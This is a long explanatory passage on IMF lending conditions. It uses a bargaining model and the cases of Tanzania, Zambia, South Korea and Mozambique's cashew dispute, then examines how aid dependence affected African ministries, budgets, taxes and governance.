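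Before the board met, the argument was mostly about the speed of budget cuts. Critics expected the IMF to recommend "frontloaded" adjustment, in which a government makes most of its cuts at the start of a programme. Over 130 organisations signed an open letter that called this structural adjustment under "a modern cloak", according to Eurodad's *Global civil society warns IMF against a return to deeper austerity* (2026). They also complained that the Fund had not published its detailed proposals. The consultation drew 83 responses, but people outside the institution had to comment without seeing those proposals.

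*IMF-required austerity cuts quadrupled over past decade* (2026), by Oxfam, one of the critics, compares 72 loans from 2012–17 with 89 from 2018 to mid-2025. The median improvement in the budget balance that the IMF required rose from 0.21 to 0.85 percent of GDP a year. More programmes also set a minimum for social spending, but the median minimum fell from 25 to 11 percent of current spending.

The first figure measures improvement in a government's budget balance, though Oxfam describes it as cuts in public spending. A government can improve its balance by raising taxes too, and Oxfam itself recommends taxes on wealth and windfall profits. The later period includes the pandemic, which left many governments with larger deficits to close, so part of the increase probably reflects the borrowers' weaker finances. The median floor could also fall because countries that previously had none adopted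 low ones. These objections weaken the claim that the IMF became four times as harsh, but there is still evidence that it was asking for considerably larger adjustments a decade after announcing a more flexible approach.

The board concluded the review on September 14, 2026. According to the Fund's account in Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable*, most directors supported earlier adjustment where necessary and feasible, provided it was realistic and took account of the effects on vulnerable households. Several warned against recommending it generally, especially for low-income countries and those in conflict. The directors also said that IMF financing "should support, not substitute for, necessary adjustment and reform".

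The board repeated the 2001 aim that programmes should avoid excessive conditions and concentrate on measures essential for stability. The IMF will also try out a "Medium-Term Structural Reform Strategy", which is to rank reforms by priority and link them to the country's payment problems. More extensive reforms are to follow in a planned sequence, coordinated with other lenders. The strategy could shorten the lists of conditions if staff have to justify each one. It also resembles the Policy Framework Paper, an earlier medium-term plan that was supposed to bring order to the lenders' demands, but under which structural conditions multiplied.

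Oxfam called the result a step back towards structural adjustment, although it welcomed the board's recognition that programmes should consider who bears the costs. Some critics wanted the IMF to require more of governments. Transparency International's *2026 Review of IMF Program Design and Conditionality* (2026) had asked for more ambitious and enforceable measures against corruption, and Oxfam itself complained that the floors on social spending were too weak. Reformers in rich and poor countries have often seen an IMF loan as a chance to get a government to do something it otherwise would not. There are reasons for each request, and together these requests help explain why the IMF has found it so difficult to keep its lists of conditions short.

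## Why governments agreed to the conditions

No treaty obliged a government to take an IMF loan, and some governments refused for years. But a country that refused usually lost far more than the loan, because other governments, the World Bank and commercial banks often held back their money until the IMF had approved a programme. A party's outside option is what it can get if it refuses the deal on offer, and many poor countries had very bad outside options in the 1980s.

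### Money that waited for the IMF

A country that cannot repay other governments takes its debts to the Paris Club, an informal group of creditor governments that first met in 1956 to deal with Argentina. Rieffel (1984), who was the US Treasury's technical expert on debt relief, describes how the Club worked in *The Paris Club, 1978-1983*. It considered a request only if the country was otherwise about to default, and it did not begin negotiating until the IMF's executive board had approved a loan large enough to carry serious conditions. Rieffel writes that the creditors were "buying" the IMF programme with their debt relief.

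This order weakened debtor governments because they had to settle with the IMF while their arrears were still growing. They could not get relief in Paris first and then bargain with the IMF from a more comfortable position. Many governments tried to deal with their creditors one at a time instead, but Rieffel found this rarely worked with the rich countries of the OECD. Between 1980 and 1985, officials from 18 African governments made 41 trips to the Paris Club and postponed $7.1 billion in payments, according to *International Financial Institutions and Economic Policy Reform in Sub-Saharan Africa* (1988).

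Under the Paris Club's *The six principles*, a debtor must still have a current IMF programme, and creditors base the amount of relief on the financing gap that the programme identifies. If they grant relief in phases, the later phases depend on the IMF's reviews, so a country that fails a review can lose both its next IMF tranche and further debt relief. Creditor governments make the same demand under the Common Framework, a newer scheme for the debts of 73 low-income countries, according to German debt campaigners in *The new old debt architecture* (2025).

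Aid followed a similar pattern. Williams calls the IMF and the World Bank "gatekeepers" and cites an estimate that 75 percent of aid to sub-Saharan Africa depended on the Bank's approval. Recipients had some room to play donors off against each other, since 25 or 30 official agencies might be working in one country. They could also point out, sometimes correctly, that the IMF's conditions contradicted the World Bank's. Donors responded by coordinating more closely. The Bank chaired 20 aid coordination meetings in 1986 and 30 in 1994.

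Commercial banks were under more pressure to reschedule than creditor governments were, and several times between 1978 and 1983 they did so without waiting for the IMF. For a few years from 1983, the IMF often waited for the banks.

All of this could happen without the creditors conspiring against the debtors. The IMF had the largest staff of experts on payment problems, so relying on its judgement was cheaper than sending a separate mission. A creditor that gave relief alone also risked freeing money that the debtor would use to pay another creditor. Rieffel reports that governments worried a good deal about "bailing out the banks" this way.

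During the Cold War, governments could in principle turn to the Soviet Union instead of the IMF. When Ghana's leaders did so in 1982, Moscow advised them to get as good a deal as they could from the IMF "without betraying the revolution". Madagascar's president also asked for Soviet help but received only limited debt relief.

### A simple model of the bargain

Let F be all the finance that a government receives if it accepts a programme, R the finance it can get if it refuses, and C the cost to it of conditions it does not want, measured in the same units. The government accepts if

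F − C ≥ R

The lender can therefore demand conditions that cost the government up to F − R. If it asks for more, the government does better by refusing.

Take an invented case in which the IMF offers a loan of 100 and other lenders have 200 to give.

| Other finance | F | R | Largest C the government will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes either way | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Half depends on the programme | 300 | 100 | 200 |
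| All depends on the programme | 300 | 0 | 300 |

In every row, the IMF lends 100 and a government that accepts receives 300 in total. The rows differ only in what the government would receive if it refused. When all the other finance depends on the programme, the IMF can demand three times as much as when none of it does, without lending more. In general, if L is the IMF's loan, O the other finance and s the share of O that depends on the programme, the largest C the government will accept is L + sO.

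This is an upper limit, and a lender may ask for much less. The government's estimates may also be wrong, especially about what will happen if it refuses. R includes more than new loans, because a government that refuses may also stop paying its old debts, and the money it keeps is part of its outside option. F and R are therefore best measured after debt payments.

### Tanzania's long refusal

Tanzania's talks with the IMF broke off in autumn 1979, and President Julius Nyerere publicly denounced the Fund as a tool of the powerful. The two sides reached an agreement the next year. Multinational Monitor (1980) reported that both had made substantial compromises and that Tanzania faced a payments deficit of about $570 million. The programme broke down before it was complete, and the two sides then argued for years, mainly over devaluation. Singh, in *Politics of Devaluation*, describes returning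 to Dar es Salaam after twelve months and hearing essentially the same arguments. Aid agencies there, including those of friendly countries, believed that the government's technical experts favoured devaluation and that the president was the main obstacle.

Tanzania could hold out because much of its aid did not depend on the IMF. The Nordic countries in particular admired Nyerere's socialism and kept supporting it, so s was low. By the middle of the decade these donors were also urging a settlement, and Tanzania was earning less foreign exchange. Ali Hassan Mwinyi succeeded Nyerere in November 1985. The Citizen's *How Tanzania started its relationship with IMF, World Bank* cites his memoir, which recalls that foreign exchange earnings had just dropped by $100 million because coffee exports were falling. In 1986 Tanzania devalued heavily and accepted an IMF loan of about $80 million. The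 loan was small compared with the gap Tanzania had reported in 1980, so most of the benefit of agreeing came from what other lenders would then do.

The timing fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that C fell when the president changed, because Nyerere had staked his reputation on resisting the IMF and Mwinyi had not. Mwinyi insists in his memoir that the negotiations began under Nyerere, which is some evidence against this explanation. But he had a motive to share the responsibility, since many Tanzanians regarded dealing with the IMF as political suicide. The weaker outside option and the new president probably both contributed, and their effects cannot be separated using one case.

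### Zambia's break and return

Zambia depended on copper for about 90 percent of its export earnings. Its terms of trade fell by nearly 75 percent between 1973 and 1985, according to the IMF's *Digging a Hole, Filling It In*. In December 1986 President Kenneth Kaunda cut the subsidy on maize, the staple food. Riots followed, in which about 100 people died, according to unofficial reports, and the government soon restored the subsidy.

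By the next April the prime minister, Kebby Musokotwane, seemed close to a new agreement in Washington. On May 1, 1987, Kaunda overruled him and announced that Zambia was rejecting "the way of the IMF". The government limited most debt payments to 10 percent of export earnings and fixed the exchange rate at 8 kwacha to the dollar. The market rate had been around 21.

The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Visit of Prime Minister Musokotwane* (1987), a file of British government papers, records how other lenders reacted when Zambia broke with the IMF. Britain withdrew £8 million it had offered in April because a deal seemed near. A further £30 million had depended on an IMF agreement from the start. The World Bank, the United States and Germany stopped supporting Zambia's currency auction, and France also made an IMF programme a precondition for aid. Treasury officials estimated Zambia had given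 up $234 million in general financial support, although British project aid and technical help continued. When Musokotwane visited Downing Street that September, Thatcher told him an agreement with the IMF was vital "in order to open other doors".

Musokotwane replied that Zambia could not double the price of maize meal when a rise of 15 percent had already caused riots. For Kaunda, C included a real chance of losing power.

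Refusing also saved money at first. The British papers cite an IMF estimate that Zambia had about SDR 800 million of debt payments due in 1987, 10 to 20 percent more than it would earn from exports. About 40 percent of this, or SDR 320 million, was owed to international institutions that did not reschedule, so Zambia would have had to pay that much under an agreement even if every other creditor had postponed its claims. Its cap on debt payments came to roughly SDR 70 million. Refusing could therefore save up to SDR 250 million, or about $320 million, compared with the $234 million it lost. The true saving was smaller, because the cap exempted some payments and an agreement might have brought new loans beyond the $234 million. Still, the sums were close enough that breaking with the IMF was not obviously foolish in the first year. Treasury officials thought that the cap and a rise in copper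 prices might allow Zambia to survive for a while.

Going without IMF support became harder over time. Zambia's arrears to the IMF passed SDR 290 million by the end of September 1987, and the Fund barred it from further borrowing. Kaunda (2007), in *Zambia's IMF break*, wrote that the economy had grown at a record rate but that the donors' measures weakened it until "we had little choice" but to return. He was defending his own decision, and higher copper prices make the growth weak evidence that breaking with the Fund worked. His account of the return is easier to believe because he admits defeat. MakanDay's *Zambia debt and the IMF* also describes growing arrears and how circumstances forced the government back into talks in 1989.

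According to Hansard, the record of the British parliament, the IMF approved a programme for Zambia in March 1990 that the Fund would monitor. Zambia was still in arrears and could not borrow from the Fund, so the Fund's own lending, L in the model, was zero. Zambia accepted the supervision because other finance might follow, which is the clearest evidence in this case that linked lending mattered.

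Zambia's break also shows that a lender can ask for too much. Colclough (1988), in *Zambian Adjustment Strategy*, blamed the enormous cost of the episode on pushing a government further and faster than its domestic politics allowed. If F − R is the most a government will accept, the lender has to know how the government measures C. Officials in Washington had less to fear from riots than Kaunda did.

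### South Korea's candidates in 1997

South Korea was much richer than Tanzania or Zambia and had come through the 1980s without rescheduling its debt. But in the autumn of 1997 its alternatives to IMF borrowing collapsed within weeks, as foreign banks stopped renewing their short-term loans to Korean banks and the central bank's usable reserves fell to a few billion dollars. On December 3 the government agreed to an IMF programme as part of a package announced at about $57 billion. About $21 billion was to come from the IMF, and most of the rest from the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and foreign governments.

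The IMF wanted assurance that the winner of the December 18 presidential election would keep to the programme, and the leading candidates pledged in writing to support it. Kim Dae-jung, the opposition candidate, had talked of renegotiating the terms, but he gave the pledge, won the election and carried out much of the programme.

The IMF understandably wanted South Korea's presidential candidates to pledge to honor the loan terms, because it was about to lend a very large sum over three years to a government two weeks away from an election. The candidates could lawfully have refused, and no court would have enforced the pledge. But refusing might have frightened off the remaining lenders within days, and voters would have known who was responsible. Koreans could still choose their president, but the candidates had already agreed to the same terms on the election's main economic question.

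The announced package was nearly three times the IMF's share, close to the proportions in the invented example. However, foreign governments were slow to release their part, and the panic eased only after foreign banks agreed at the end of December to renew their loans. The most important finance was therefore money that Korea had already borrowed and could not repay at once. Some of the conditions also suited Kim, who had long criticised the country's large family-owned conglomerates and now had outside support for reforming them.

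### Softer terms for useful borrowers

A lender sometimes demands less than a borrower would accept, and its leading shareholders may want something other than reform. According to the IMF's *Lending for Adjustment and Growth*, from 1964 the Fund attached binding performance criteria to all its larger standard loans except Britain's loan of November 1967. Developing countries protested. Zormelo's 1996 working paper, *Is Aid Conditionality Consistent with National Sovereignty?*, leaves open whether the Fund favoured Britain or simply thought that its problems needed less discipline.

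Other exceptions look more political. Pakistan in 1981 was the only clear case Rieffel could find after 1978 of the Paris Club giving relief to a country that was not about to default. Pakistan was then the West's main partner against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Zormelo cites a finding that American pressure lay behind a World Bank loan to Argentina in 1988. According to *Structural Adjustment in a Changing World* (1994), from the United Nations Research Institute for Social Development (UNRISD), the terms of adjustment depended partly on a debtor's bargaining power, which Cold War rivalry had increased for poor countries in the 1950s and 1960s.

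Anyone can pick cases like these to suit an argument. In *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland ran a more systematic test, comparing IMF loans to countries with and without a temporary seat on the United Nations Security Council. Ten countries hold these seats at a time, each for two years. A seat makes a country's vote more valuable to the United States and other large IMF shareholders. Regional groups largely decide whose turn it is, so a country is unlikely to get a seat because of the state of its economy. Across up to 314 loans to 101 countries between 1992 and 2008, they found that countries with a seat received about 30 percent fewer conditions.

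The seats are not assigned at random, and fewer conditions may not mean easier ones. But the result is hard to explain if IMF staff set terms based only on economic need. It suggests that some borrowers got their loans partly in exchange for diplomatic support.

Weak countries without a valuable vote sometimes won concessions too, because the IMF wanted to lend. At its 1979 annual meeting in Belgrade, finance ministers complained that the IMF was standing aside while oil importers struggled. Its managing director, de Larosière, later recalled telling his staff, "You have to be sellers." That year Sierra Leone refused to devalue further, and de Larosière gave way and recommended its loan. Directors with 53 percent of the votes objected that the programme was too weak, but after a long argument the board cut the first instalment from SDR 9 million to SDR 7.5 million and approved the rest. Sierra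 Leone completed the programme and repaid the loan on schedule.

### Whether the governments consented

A government that accepts a loan because every alternative is worse has still made a choice, but people disagree about what that choice justifies.

Stephen Krasner, an American scholar of international relations, distinguishes contracts from coercion in *Sovereignty* (1999). Both sides enter a contract voluntarily and expect to be better off than they would be without it, whereas in coercion the stronger side threatens to make the weaker one worse off than it already is. Krasner treats conditional lending as a contract, even though it gives outsiders influence over a country's internal affairs, so a state can freely give up some of its autonomy. In the model, every programme that a government accepts passes this test for a contract, including one with a C of 299 when all the finance is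 linked.

Much then depends on why R is low. If copper prices have collapsed, a lender that offers money on hard terms still improves the country's position. If creditors have agreed to withhold money they would otherwise have provided, a borrower that accepts their terms is closer to yielding to a threat. The debt crisis had elements of both. Creditors had no duty to forgive what they were owed, and Britain made its 1987 offer to Zambia only because it expected an IMF deal. But members of the Paris Club promise to act as a group towards each debtor. In an ordinary market, sellers who did this would be a cartel, and a buyer's consent would count for less.

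Zormelo makes a legal argument. A modern state is sovereign if it answers only to international law, including the agreements it has joined. An international organisation infringes a member's sovereignty only if it exceeds the powers its members gave it. The IMF's members amended its founding articles in 1969 to include conditionality, and governments joined knowing that loans came with conditions. They may also refuse a loan. Zormelo admits that borrowers often had no other source of money, that other lenders waited for the institutions' "seal of approval", and that the two sides did not negotiate as equals. But Zormelo concludes that governments accepted conditions voluntarily, because they had often rejected loans or failed to keep to the terms.

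This is a persuasive account of legal sovereignty, since Zambia broke with the IMF and remained both a sovereign state and a member of the Fund. The argument shows much less about policy autonomy, and Zormelo deliberately sets aside whether the system was fair. Some governments did refuse the conditions, but that is little evidence about those that needed the money too much to refuse. Zormelo also appeals to the principle that states must keep their promises, which fits repayment better than policy conditions because, under the IMF's own guidelines, a loan arrangement is not an international agreement.

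Williams finds "a certain naivety" in the argument that governments freely contracted into these agreements, and thinks it overlooks a larger change in how sovereignty was justified. Since the French Revolution, people had come to justify a state's independence by what it did for its people, such as providing good government and economic development. Donors in the 1980s concluded that many governments were failing at both, and felt entitled to pursue these goals themselves. In Williams's word, the goals "trumped" sovereignty. This helps explain why the poorest African states lost far more control than Latin American or South East Asian ones, though Williams concedes that the simpler reason may be that states in those other regions had stronger economies and administrations.

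The lenders still wanted the government's signature. Williams notes that ministers signed letters agreeing to each World Bank project and that the Bank carefully described its decisions as the outcome of discussion. This suggests that donors still thought failing governments had some right to decide. Seeking consent may have been partly for show, but it also protected the lenders from responsibility for the results.

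Zormelo agrees with part of Williams's reasoning. On this view, the state is sovereign and a government only derives its authority from the citizens, so donors may justly put political conditions on a tyrant if the citizens want change. But lenders negotiated with ministers who acted in the citizens' name. Those citizens could not vote out the IMF's directors, and in many of these countries they could not vote out their own government either.

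### Leaders who wanted the conditions

Governments can be divided over conditions, although in the model so far the government is a single bargainer that dislikes every condition. Zambia's prime minister privately favoured the terms that the president rejected, and donors in Tanzania believed the experts disagreed with Nyerere. In *The IMF and Economic Development* (2003), Vreeland argues that some leaders went to the IMF because they wanted the conditions. One example is Uruguay, which entered a programme in 1990 despite comfortable foreign reserves. President Luis Alberto Lacalle wanted to cut the deficit but faced strong domestic opposition.

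A loan condition helps a leader who wants a reform that parliament opposes, because rejecting the reform then means losing the loan. Members who would otherwise reject a pension cut may vote for it if they value the loan more than they fear the political damage. The leader can also blame the IMF for the cut afterwards.

In the model, C is then negative for the leader. Suppose F = 100, R = 120 and C = −30. The leader gains 130 by accepting and 120 by refusing, and so accepts a programme that brings the country less money. If the same conditions cost the citizens 40, they end up with 60 instead of 120. The leader's consent is entirely free, but the citizens are worse off than if the IMF had never made the offer. If the citizens support the reform or gain from it later, their C also becomes negative, and a leader who used the IMF to get past a few powerful opponents may have served them well.

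It is hard to know how common this was, because leaders who wanted the conditions had good reason to complain about them in public. They could shift the blame only if voters believed that the IMF had insisted.

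## What aid dependence did to ministries, budgets and voters

A government that relies on outside money for many years changes in ways that no loan condition requires. Skilled officials leave for better-paid work on donors' projects, ministers explain their spending to donors before they explain it to parliament, and collecting taxes becomes less urgent. This section starts with a long dispute over cashew nuts in Mozambique, which was among the most aid-dependent countries in the world.

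### Mozambique and its donors

Mozambique won independence from Portugal in 1975 and joined the IMF and the World Bank in 1984. It began its first structural adjustment programme in 1987, during a civil war. Plank (1993) reports in *Aid, Debt, and the End of Sovereignty* that by 1990 the country's output was about $80 per person and it received about $60 per person in aid. Its aid per person was almost twice the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

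Aid to Mozambique was equal to two-thirds of measured output, so a pause by one large donor could disrupt the whole economy. The World Bank paid out nothing to the country between December 1990 and August 1992. The European Community suspended its support for imports until the government accounted for earlier aid, and Sweden cut its aid partly for the same reason. In its plan for 1992, the government attributed much of the recent slowdown in growth to late donor payments, which had held back imports. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible given how much the country depended on aid.

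Some donors doubted there was a government to deal with. One aid agency official told Plank in 1991 that the agency gave aid from government to government, but "there is no government here", so it would have to build one up. Others thought the lenders were too lenient, and another official called the World Bank a "door-mat" because the conditions on its recent loans were so soft.

Plank described the Mozambican government's position as a "complex and perilous balancing act", in which it had to keep the aid coming without losing its supporters at home. De Renzio and Hanlon (2007), who quote the phrase, add that officials became very good at it. They learned to handle the priorities of many agencies and respond warmly to each one's agenda, but the government never managed to put forward a strong national project of its own. Hanlon argues in *Following donor-designed path to Mozambique's $2.2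 billion secret debt deal* that donors also used rewards and penalties to persuade much of the elite that market reforms served its interests.

### The cashew decision

In the 1960s Mozambique grew up to half of the world's cashews. The new government banned exports of raw nuts in 1978 so that local factories would shell them. The ban made nuts cheap for the factories at the expense of farmers, who could no longer sell abroad. In 1991–92 the government replaced the ban with a tax and quota on exports, and later dropped the quota.

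World Bank staff also wanted the tax gone, and they had a reasonable case. About a million farming families grew cashews, and many of them were very poor. A 1995 study for the Bank found that the factories' machines broke so many kernels that shelling added little or no value. A Bank official later called the tax cut "one of the few pro-poor things the World Bank could implement".

*When Economic Reform Goes Wrong* (McMillan, Rodrik and Welch, 2002) describes how the demand reached the government through the Bank's lending plan for 1996–2000. Mozambique could borrow $665 million if it met a set of conditions that included freeing the cashew trade, and $240 million if it did not. The Bank's former country director, Phyllis Pomerantz, said that there was no specific "conditionality" on cashews. That may be true in the narrow sense that no instalment of an agreed loan depended on them. But Mozambique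 could borrow $425 million more, or $85 million a year, by meeting the conditions, which in the bargaining model is the gap between accepting and refusing. Even though the money had to be repaid, it gave ministers a reason to accept a cashew policy they thought harmful.

The two sides agreed to cut the tax in steps, from 20 percent in 1995–96 to zero by 2000–01. But by the end of 1994, while export restrictions still protected the state's factories, the government had sold them to private owners, most of them Mozambican. The World Bank had advised it to free the trade first. The new owners said the government had promised them a period of protection, and the processors' association said that at least one sale contract guaranteed a supply of nuts. In 1996 the International Finance Corporation, the Bank's arm for private business, put $3 million into a mechanised factory of the kind that the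 Bank had judged unviable in a study a year earlier.

The factories employed about 10,000 people in 1997, when they began to close. By 2001 none of the highly mechanised ones was running. Owners said raw nut exports had left them short of supplies. A Bank official replied that several factories belonged to trading companies, which exported raw nuts themselves when that was more profitable.

McMillan and colleagues estimated who gained and lost from lifting the ban, using average prices and quantities for the ten seasons up to 2000–01.

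| Group | Estimated change, $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Traders and exporters | +8.2 |
| Farmers | +5.3 |
| Government, from the export tax | +2.0 |
| Factory owners | −8.9 |
| Factory workers | −6.1 |

The gains exceed the losses by about half a million dollars a year, a tiny sum even for a poor country. The farmers' gain is the increase in their price, from $134 to $268 a tonne, multiplied by average sales of about 39,500 tonnes. Shared among a million households, that gain is roughly $5 each, less than four days' pay at the minimum wage.

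The two figures that mattered most in the public argument, the farmers' gain and the workers' loss, are both open to question. McMillan and colleagues assumed that farmers would have sold no more than their wartime average if the ban had stayed, although the war ended in 1992 and peace alone should have raised sales. If farmers would have sold more under the ban, they earned the full price rise on more of their nuts, so the estimate of their gain is probably a little too low. The estimate of the workers' loss is based on about 8,100 jobs and on the assumption that nobody who lost one found other work. The World Bank's consultant counted only one factory operating in 1994, so protection might not have saved all those jobs. Rodrik told the Harvard Gazette (2003) that the Bank had exaggerated the benefits and its opponents the costs.

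The farmers gained so little partly because they did not sell at the port. A village trader bought their nuts and sold them to a larger trader, who sold them to an exporter. At each stage a few buyers could hold the price down. Let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the number of competing buyers at the three stages, and let ε measure how strongly farmers' supply responds to price. Ignoring transport costs, the farmer's share of the export price after tax is

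[n₁ε / (1 + n₁ε)] × [n₂ε / (1 + n₂ε)] × [n₃ε / (1 + n₃ε)]

The World Bank's study put the supply elasticity, ε, at 0.25 over the medium term, meaning that a 10 percent price rise brings 2.5 percent more nuts. If a farmer can reach only one village trader, the farmer gets at most 0.25 / 1.25, or a fifth, of the export price, however many exporters compete in the city. With countless traders but only three exporters, the share is about 43 percent. India bought 84 percent of the raw cashews traded internationally in the 1990s, so Mozambique had moved from a market with many buyers to one with a single dominant buyer.

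Cutting the tax solved none of these problems. Better roads, credit and competition in the villages would have helped more, but they would have taken years, while a government can cut a tax at once to satisfy a lender.

The government could also restore the tax at once, and this risk hurt the reform too. A new cashew tree takes three to five years to bear fruit, so farmers would plant only if they expected good prices to last. They had little reason to expect that, because the government never announced the schedule of tax cuts and people regarded the reform as a "World Bank policy". Fewer than a quarter of households planted any trees, roughly enough to replace those that died. Owners kept their idle factories and many workers waited for their old jobs, apparently expecting a reversal. McMillan and colleagues blame conditionality for part of this. A government that adopts a policy to qualify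 for a loan shows only that it wants the loan, so people reasonably doubt that the policy will last.

In October 1999 parliament, which had considered a complete ban on exporting raw nuts, raised the tax to between 18 and 22 percent and gave Mozambican processors the first right to buy them. The government then set the tax at 18 percent, although it had agreed with the Bank to reduce it to zero. Parliament's legal sovereignty therefore had some practical effect, and lenders still granted Mozambique more debt relief in 2001. But most of the large factories had already shut, and the higher tax did not reopen them.

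President Joaquim Chissano said in 2001 that Mozambique "had to liberalize" raw cashew exports to get other benefits from the lenders. His government had other reasons too, since it agreed with the World Bank on the general direction and disagreed mainly about speed. Research on the dispute also depended on the Bank's money. After angry factory owners confronted the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, in 1997, the Bank paid for a new study, which favoured protecting the factories for a time. It then paid for at least two more studies.

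### Project units and the officials they hired

Donors that paid for projects such as irrigation schemes wanted accounts their own auditors would accept, but many African ministries could not provide them. In 1990, Burundi had one qualified accountant in its public sector, and Mali had six. Donors therefore set up project units, separate offices with their own staff and funding that did not pass through the government's budget.

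*Foreign Aid, Institutions, and Governance in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Bräutigam and Knack, 2004) collects evidence of how common these units were and how they affected the ministries around them. Between 1985 and 1995, most donors in Mali used them, and the World Bank and the American and German aid agencies used them for all their projects there.

The units needed good local staff, and the best candidates often worked for the government. A donor's farm project in Kenya hired seven economists away from the civil service at $3,000 to $6,000 a month, when the government paid about $250. The ministry could not match those salaries, and the colleagues who stayed had more work and lower morale.

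Officials who stayed in their posts also spent much of their time dealing with donors. In Ghana, donors' supervision missions took up as many as 44 weeks a year for some senior officials. A 1989 donor study advised one country in economic crisis to cut its 800 aid projects to 300 or 400, but three years later the country had 2,000.

Each donor got a better-run project by hiring a capable economist from the civil service to lead it, while the harm was spread over everyone else who depended on the ministry. A donor that refused would have had a worse project without protecting the ministry, because the next donor would have hired the economist. Bräutigam and Knack compare such situations to a common pasture that each herder has an interest in overgrazing.

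The units also gave ministry officials less practice at planning and negotiating, because foreign experts did that work. Officials who argued with a donor only delayed the money, and World Bank researchers found that Zambian ministries became passive once they understood that donors meant to set policy.

Some of this weakness had other causes. In Ghana, the real pay of top ministry officials had fallen to 11 percent of its 1975 level by 1983, before the country's adjustment programme, so many had reason to leave even without a donor's offer. Elsewhere, Botswana and Mauritius made good use of outside experts, and South Korea and Taiwan built strong administrations while receiving a great deal of aid. All four governments had clear plans of their own and fitted the help into them.

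### Budgets that parliaments could not see

Parliaments usually control a government by voting on its budget, but much of the aid never appeared in the budget. Donors financed more than 30 percent of the Tanzanian government's spending in the mid-1990s, yet the 1996–97 budget left out 70 percent of their money. Members of parliament could therefore approve the budget without knowing how much the state was spending or on what.

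Finance and planning ministries also lost track of aid projects. Senegal's planning ministry was supposed to approve every investment project, but in 1995 only half of the aid-funded projects went through it. Other ministries had negotiated the rest directly with donors. Mali's planning office had the same problem. A minister who found a willing donor could avoid arguing with colleagues about whose project mattered most.

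Donor-funded projects created costs for later governments. A donor might build a clinic, but the state would have to pay the nurses and repair the roof for decades. The minister who opened the clinic and the donor who paid for it got credit immediately, and neither had to find the money for its upkeep.

The fullest discussion of a government's plans often took place abroad. In December 1991, before it had held a multi-party election, Mozambique presented its economic strategy for the next three years to its donors at a meeting in Paris. Donors at such meetings could ask hard questions and withhold money if they disliked the answers. Members of parliament had less information and could withhold much less money.

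The scrutiny had some value. When the European Community demanded to know what had happened to earlier aid, it was acting for its own taxpayers, but Mozambicans also had an interest in the answer. However, officials learned to satisfy the people abroad who could stop the money.

### Taxes and accountability

Many historians trace representative government in Europe partly to bargaining over taxes. Rulers needed money, usually for war, and the people who had it demanded a say in return. By this argument, a government that gets its money from abroad has less need to bargain with its citizens. Oil revenue may have a similar effect. *Does foreign aid undermine political institutions?* (Jones and Tarp, 2015) disputes the argument, but notes that the economist Angus Deaton accepts it for countries where aid is very large compared with the government's budget.

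Aid can also reduce tax revenue directly. Donors import vehicles duty-free, and their foreign staff rarely pay local income tax. Bräutigam and Knack report that Tanzania once taxed a government wage bill of $100 million while aid programmes spent $200 million on untaxed foreign experts.

They also tested whether aid was associated with lower taxes in 24 African countries from 1982 to 1999, allowing for each country's initial tax level, political violence, and population and income growth. For every extra percentage point of national income a country received in aid, its tax revenue fell by about a third of a percentage point of GDP.

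The tax data are doubtful, however. They show Sudan's tax revenue falling from 81 percent of GDP to 6.8 percent, and a poor country could hardly have collected 81 percent. Average tax revenue in the sample fell by 4.3 points, but by only about 1.2 without Sudan. One such figure among 24 may also have affected the estimate for aid. The wider trend gives their view some support. Tax revenue in low-income countries fell from 17 to 14.3 percent of GDP between the mid-1970s and the late 1990s, while it rose in middle-income ones. But falling export prices and freer trade could also have reduced revenue in poor countries, many of which relied on taxes at the border.

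The comparison with oil also has limits, because donors usually say what their money is for and can withdraw it if a government behaves badly, while oil revenue comes without such conditions. Many IMF programmes have also required governments to raise more tax. A government that raises a tax because the IMF requires it may still face angry taxpayers, but it cannot easily bargain with them over the rate.

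### Whether aid weakened the state or went to weak states

Countries with weak governments tend to receive more aid. Mozambique's war destroyed much of its administration and also brought in relief money, so a simple comparison of countries that received more and less aid would make the aid look responsible for some of the war's damage. But some donors reward governments that are already improving, which can make aid look more effective than it is.

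Bräutigam and Knack tried to separate cause from effect in 32 African countries between 1982 and 1997. They used ratings from the International Country Risk Guide, a commercial service for investors, which scored corruption, the rule of law and the quality of the bureaucracy on a combined 18-point scale. In their first test, countries with more aid did worse over the period, after allowing for their starting score, growth and political violence, but the result was not statistically significant at the usual level.

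Bräutigam and Knack then tried to isolate the part of aid unrelated to how well a country was governed. Small countries receive more aid for their size because donors like to be present everywhere, and former colonies receive more from their former rulers. They predicted each country's aid from such facts, including its initial income and infant mortality, and used the prediction in place of the actual figure. The harm now looked larger and statistically firmer. Extra aid worth 12 percent of national income lowered the score by about one point. By that estimate, the difference in aid between Tanzania and Botswana would account for 1.3 points out of 18, which is noticeable but modest.

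This method works only if the facts used to predict aid have no other effect on how a country is governed. Income probably does have another effect, because a poor state has less to spend on judges and clerks whether or not it receives aid. Bräutigam and Knack found no sign of this problem in their statistical checks, but such checks can miss it. Aid's effect was also clear only for the years up to 1990. They suggest that donors became more selective after the Cold War and cared more about good government. Bräutigam and Knack thought that many African countries needed more aid, given differently.

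Jones and Tarp (2015), in *Does foreign aid harm political institutions?*, reached the opposite conclusion for 1983 to 2010. They doubted that anyone could find a fully convincing way to predict aid, so they tried several methods, some comparing countries over the whole period and others following them over spells of a few years. They found a small positive effect on political institutions with each method. Most of it came from steady aid meant to improve government, such as support for elections or courts. Aid that rose and fell sharply seemed to do less good, and aid for other purposes had no clear effect.

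Other researchers are also less pessimistic about aid. In *Foreign Aid and Statehood in Africa*, Goldsmith found no harm to democracy or economic freedom and perhaps a slight benefit. Broich, Szirmai and Thomsson conclude that a country's long-term political history explains the recent quality of its bureaucracy better than aid does. According to *The Amplification Effect*, aid strengthens whatever political system a country already has, which would produce good results in some samples and bad ones in others.

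The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Jones and Tarp looked at political institutions and Goldsmith at democracy and economic freedom, while Bräutigam and Knack looked at corruption, law and bureaucracy. A country can hold freer elections in the same years that its planning ministry loses its best economists. The evidence that aid in general ruins states is weak, but there is better evidence that some ways of giving it, such as separate project units and money outside the budget, took staff and information away from governments.

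### Loan conditions and the quality of the bureaucracy

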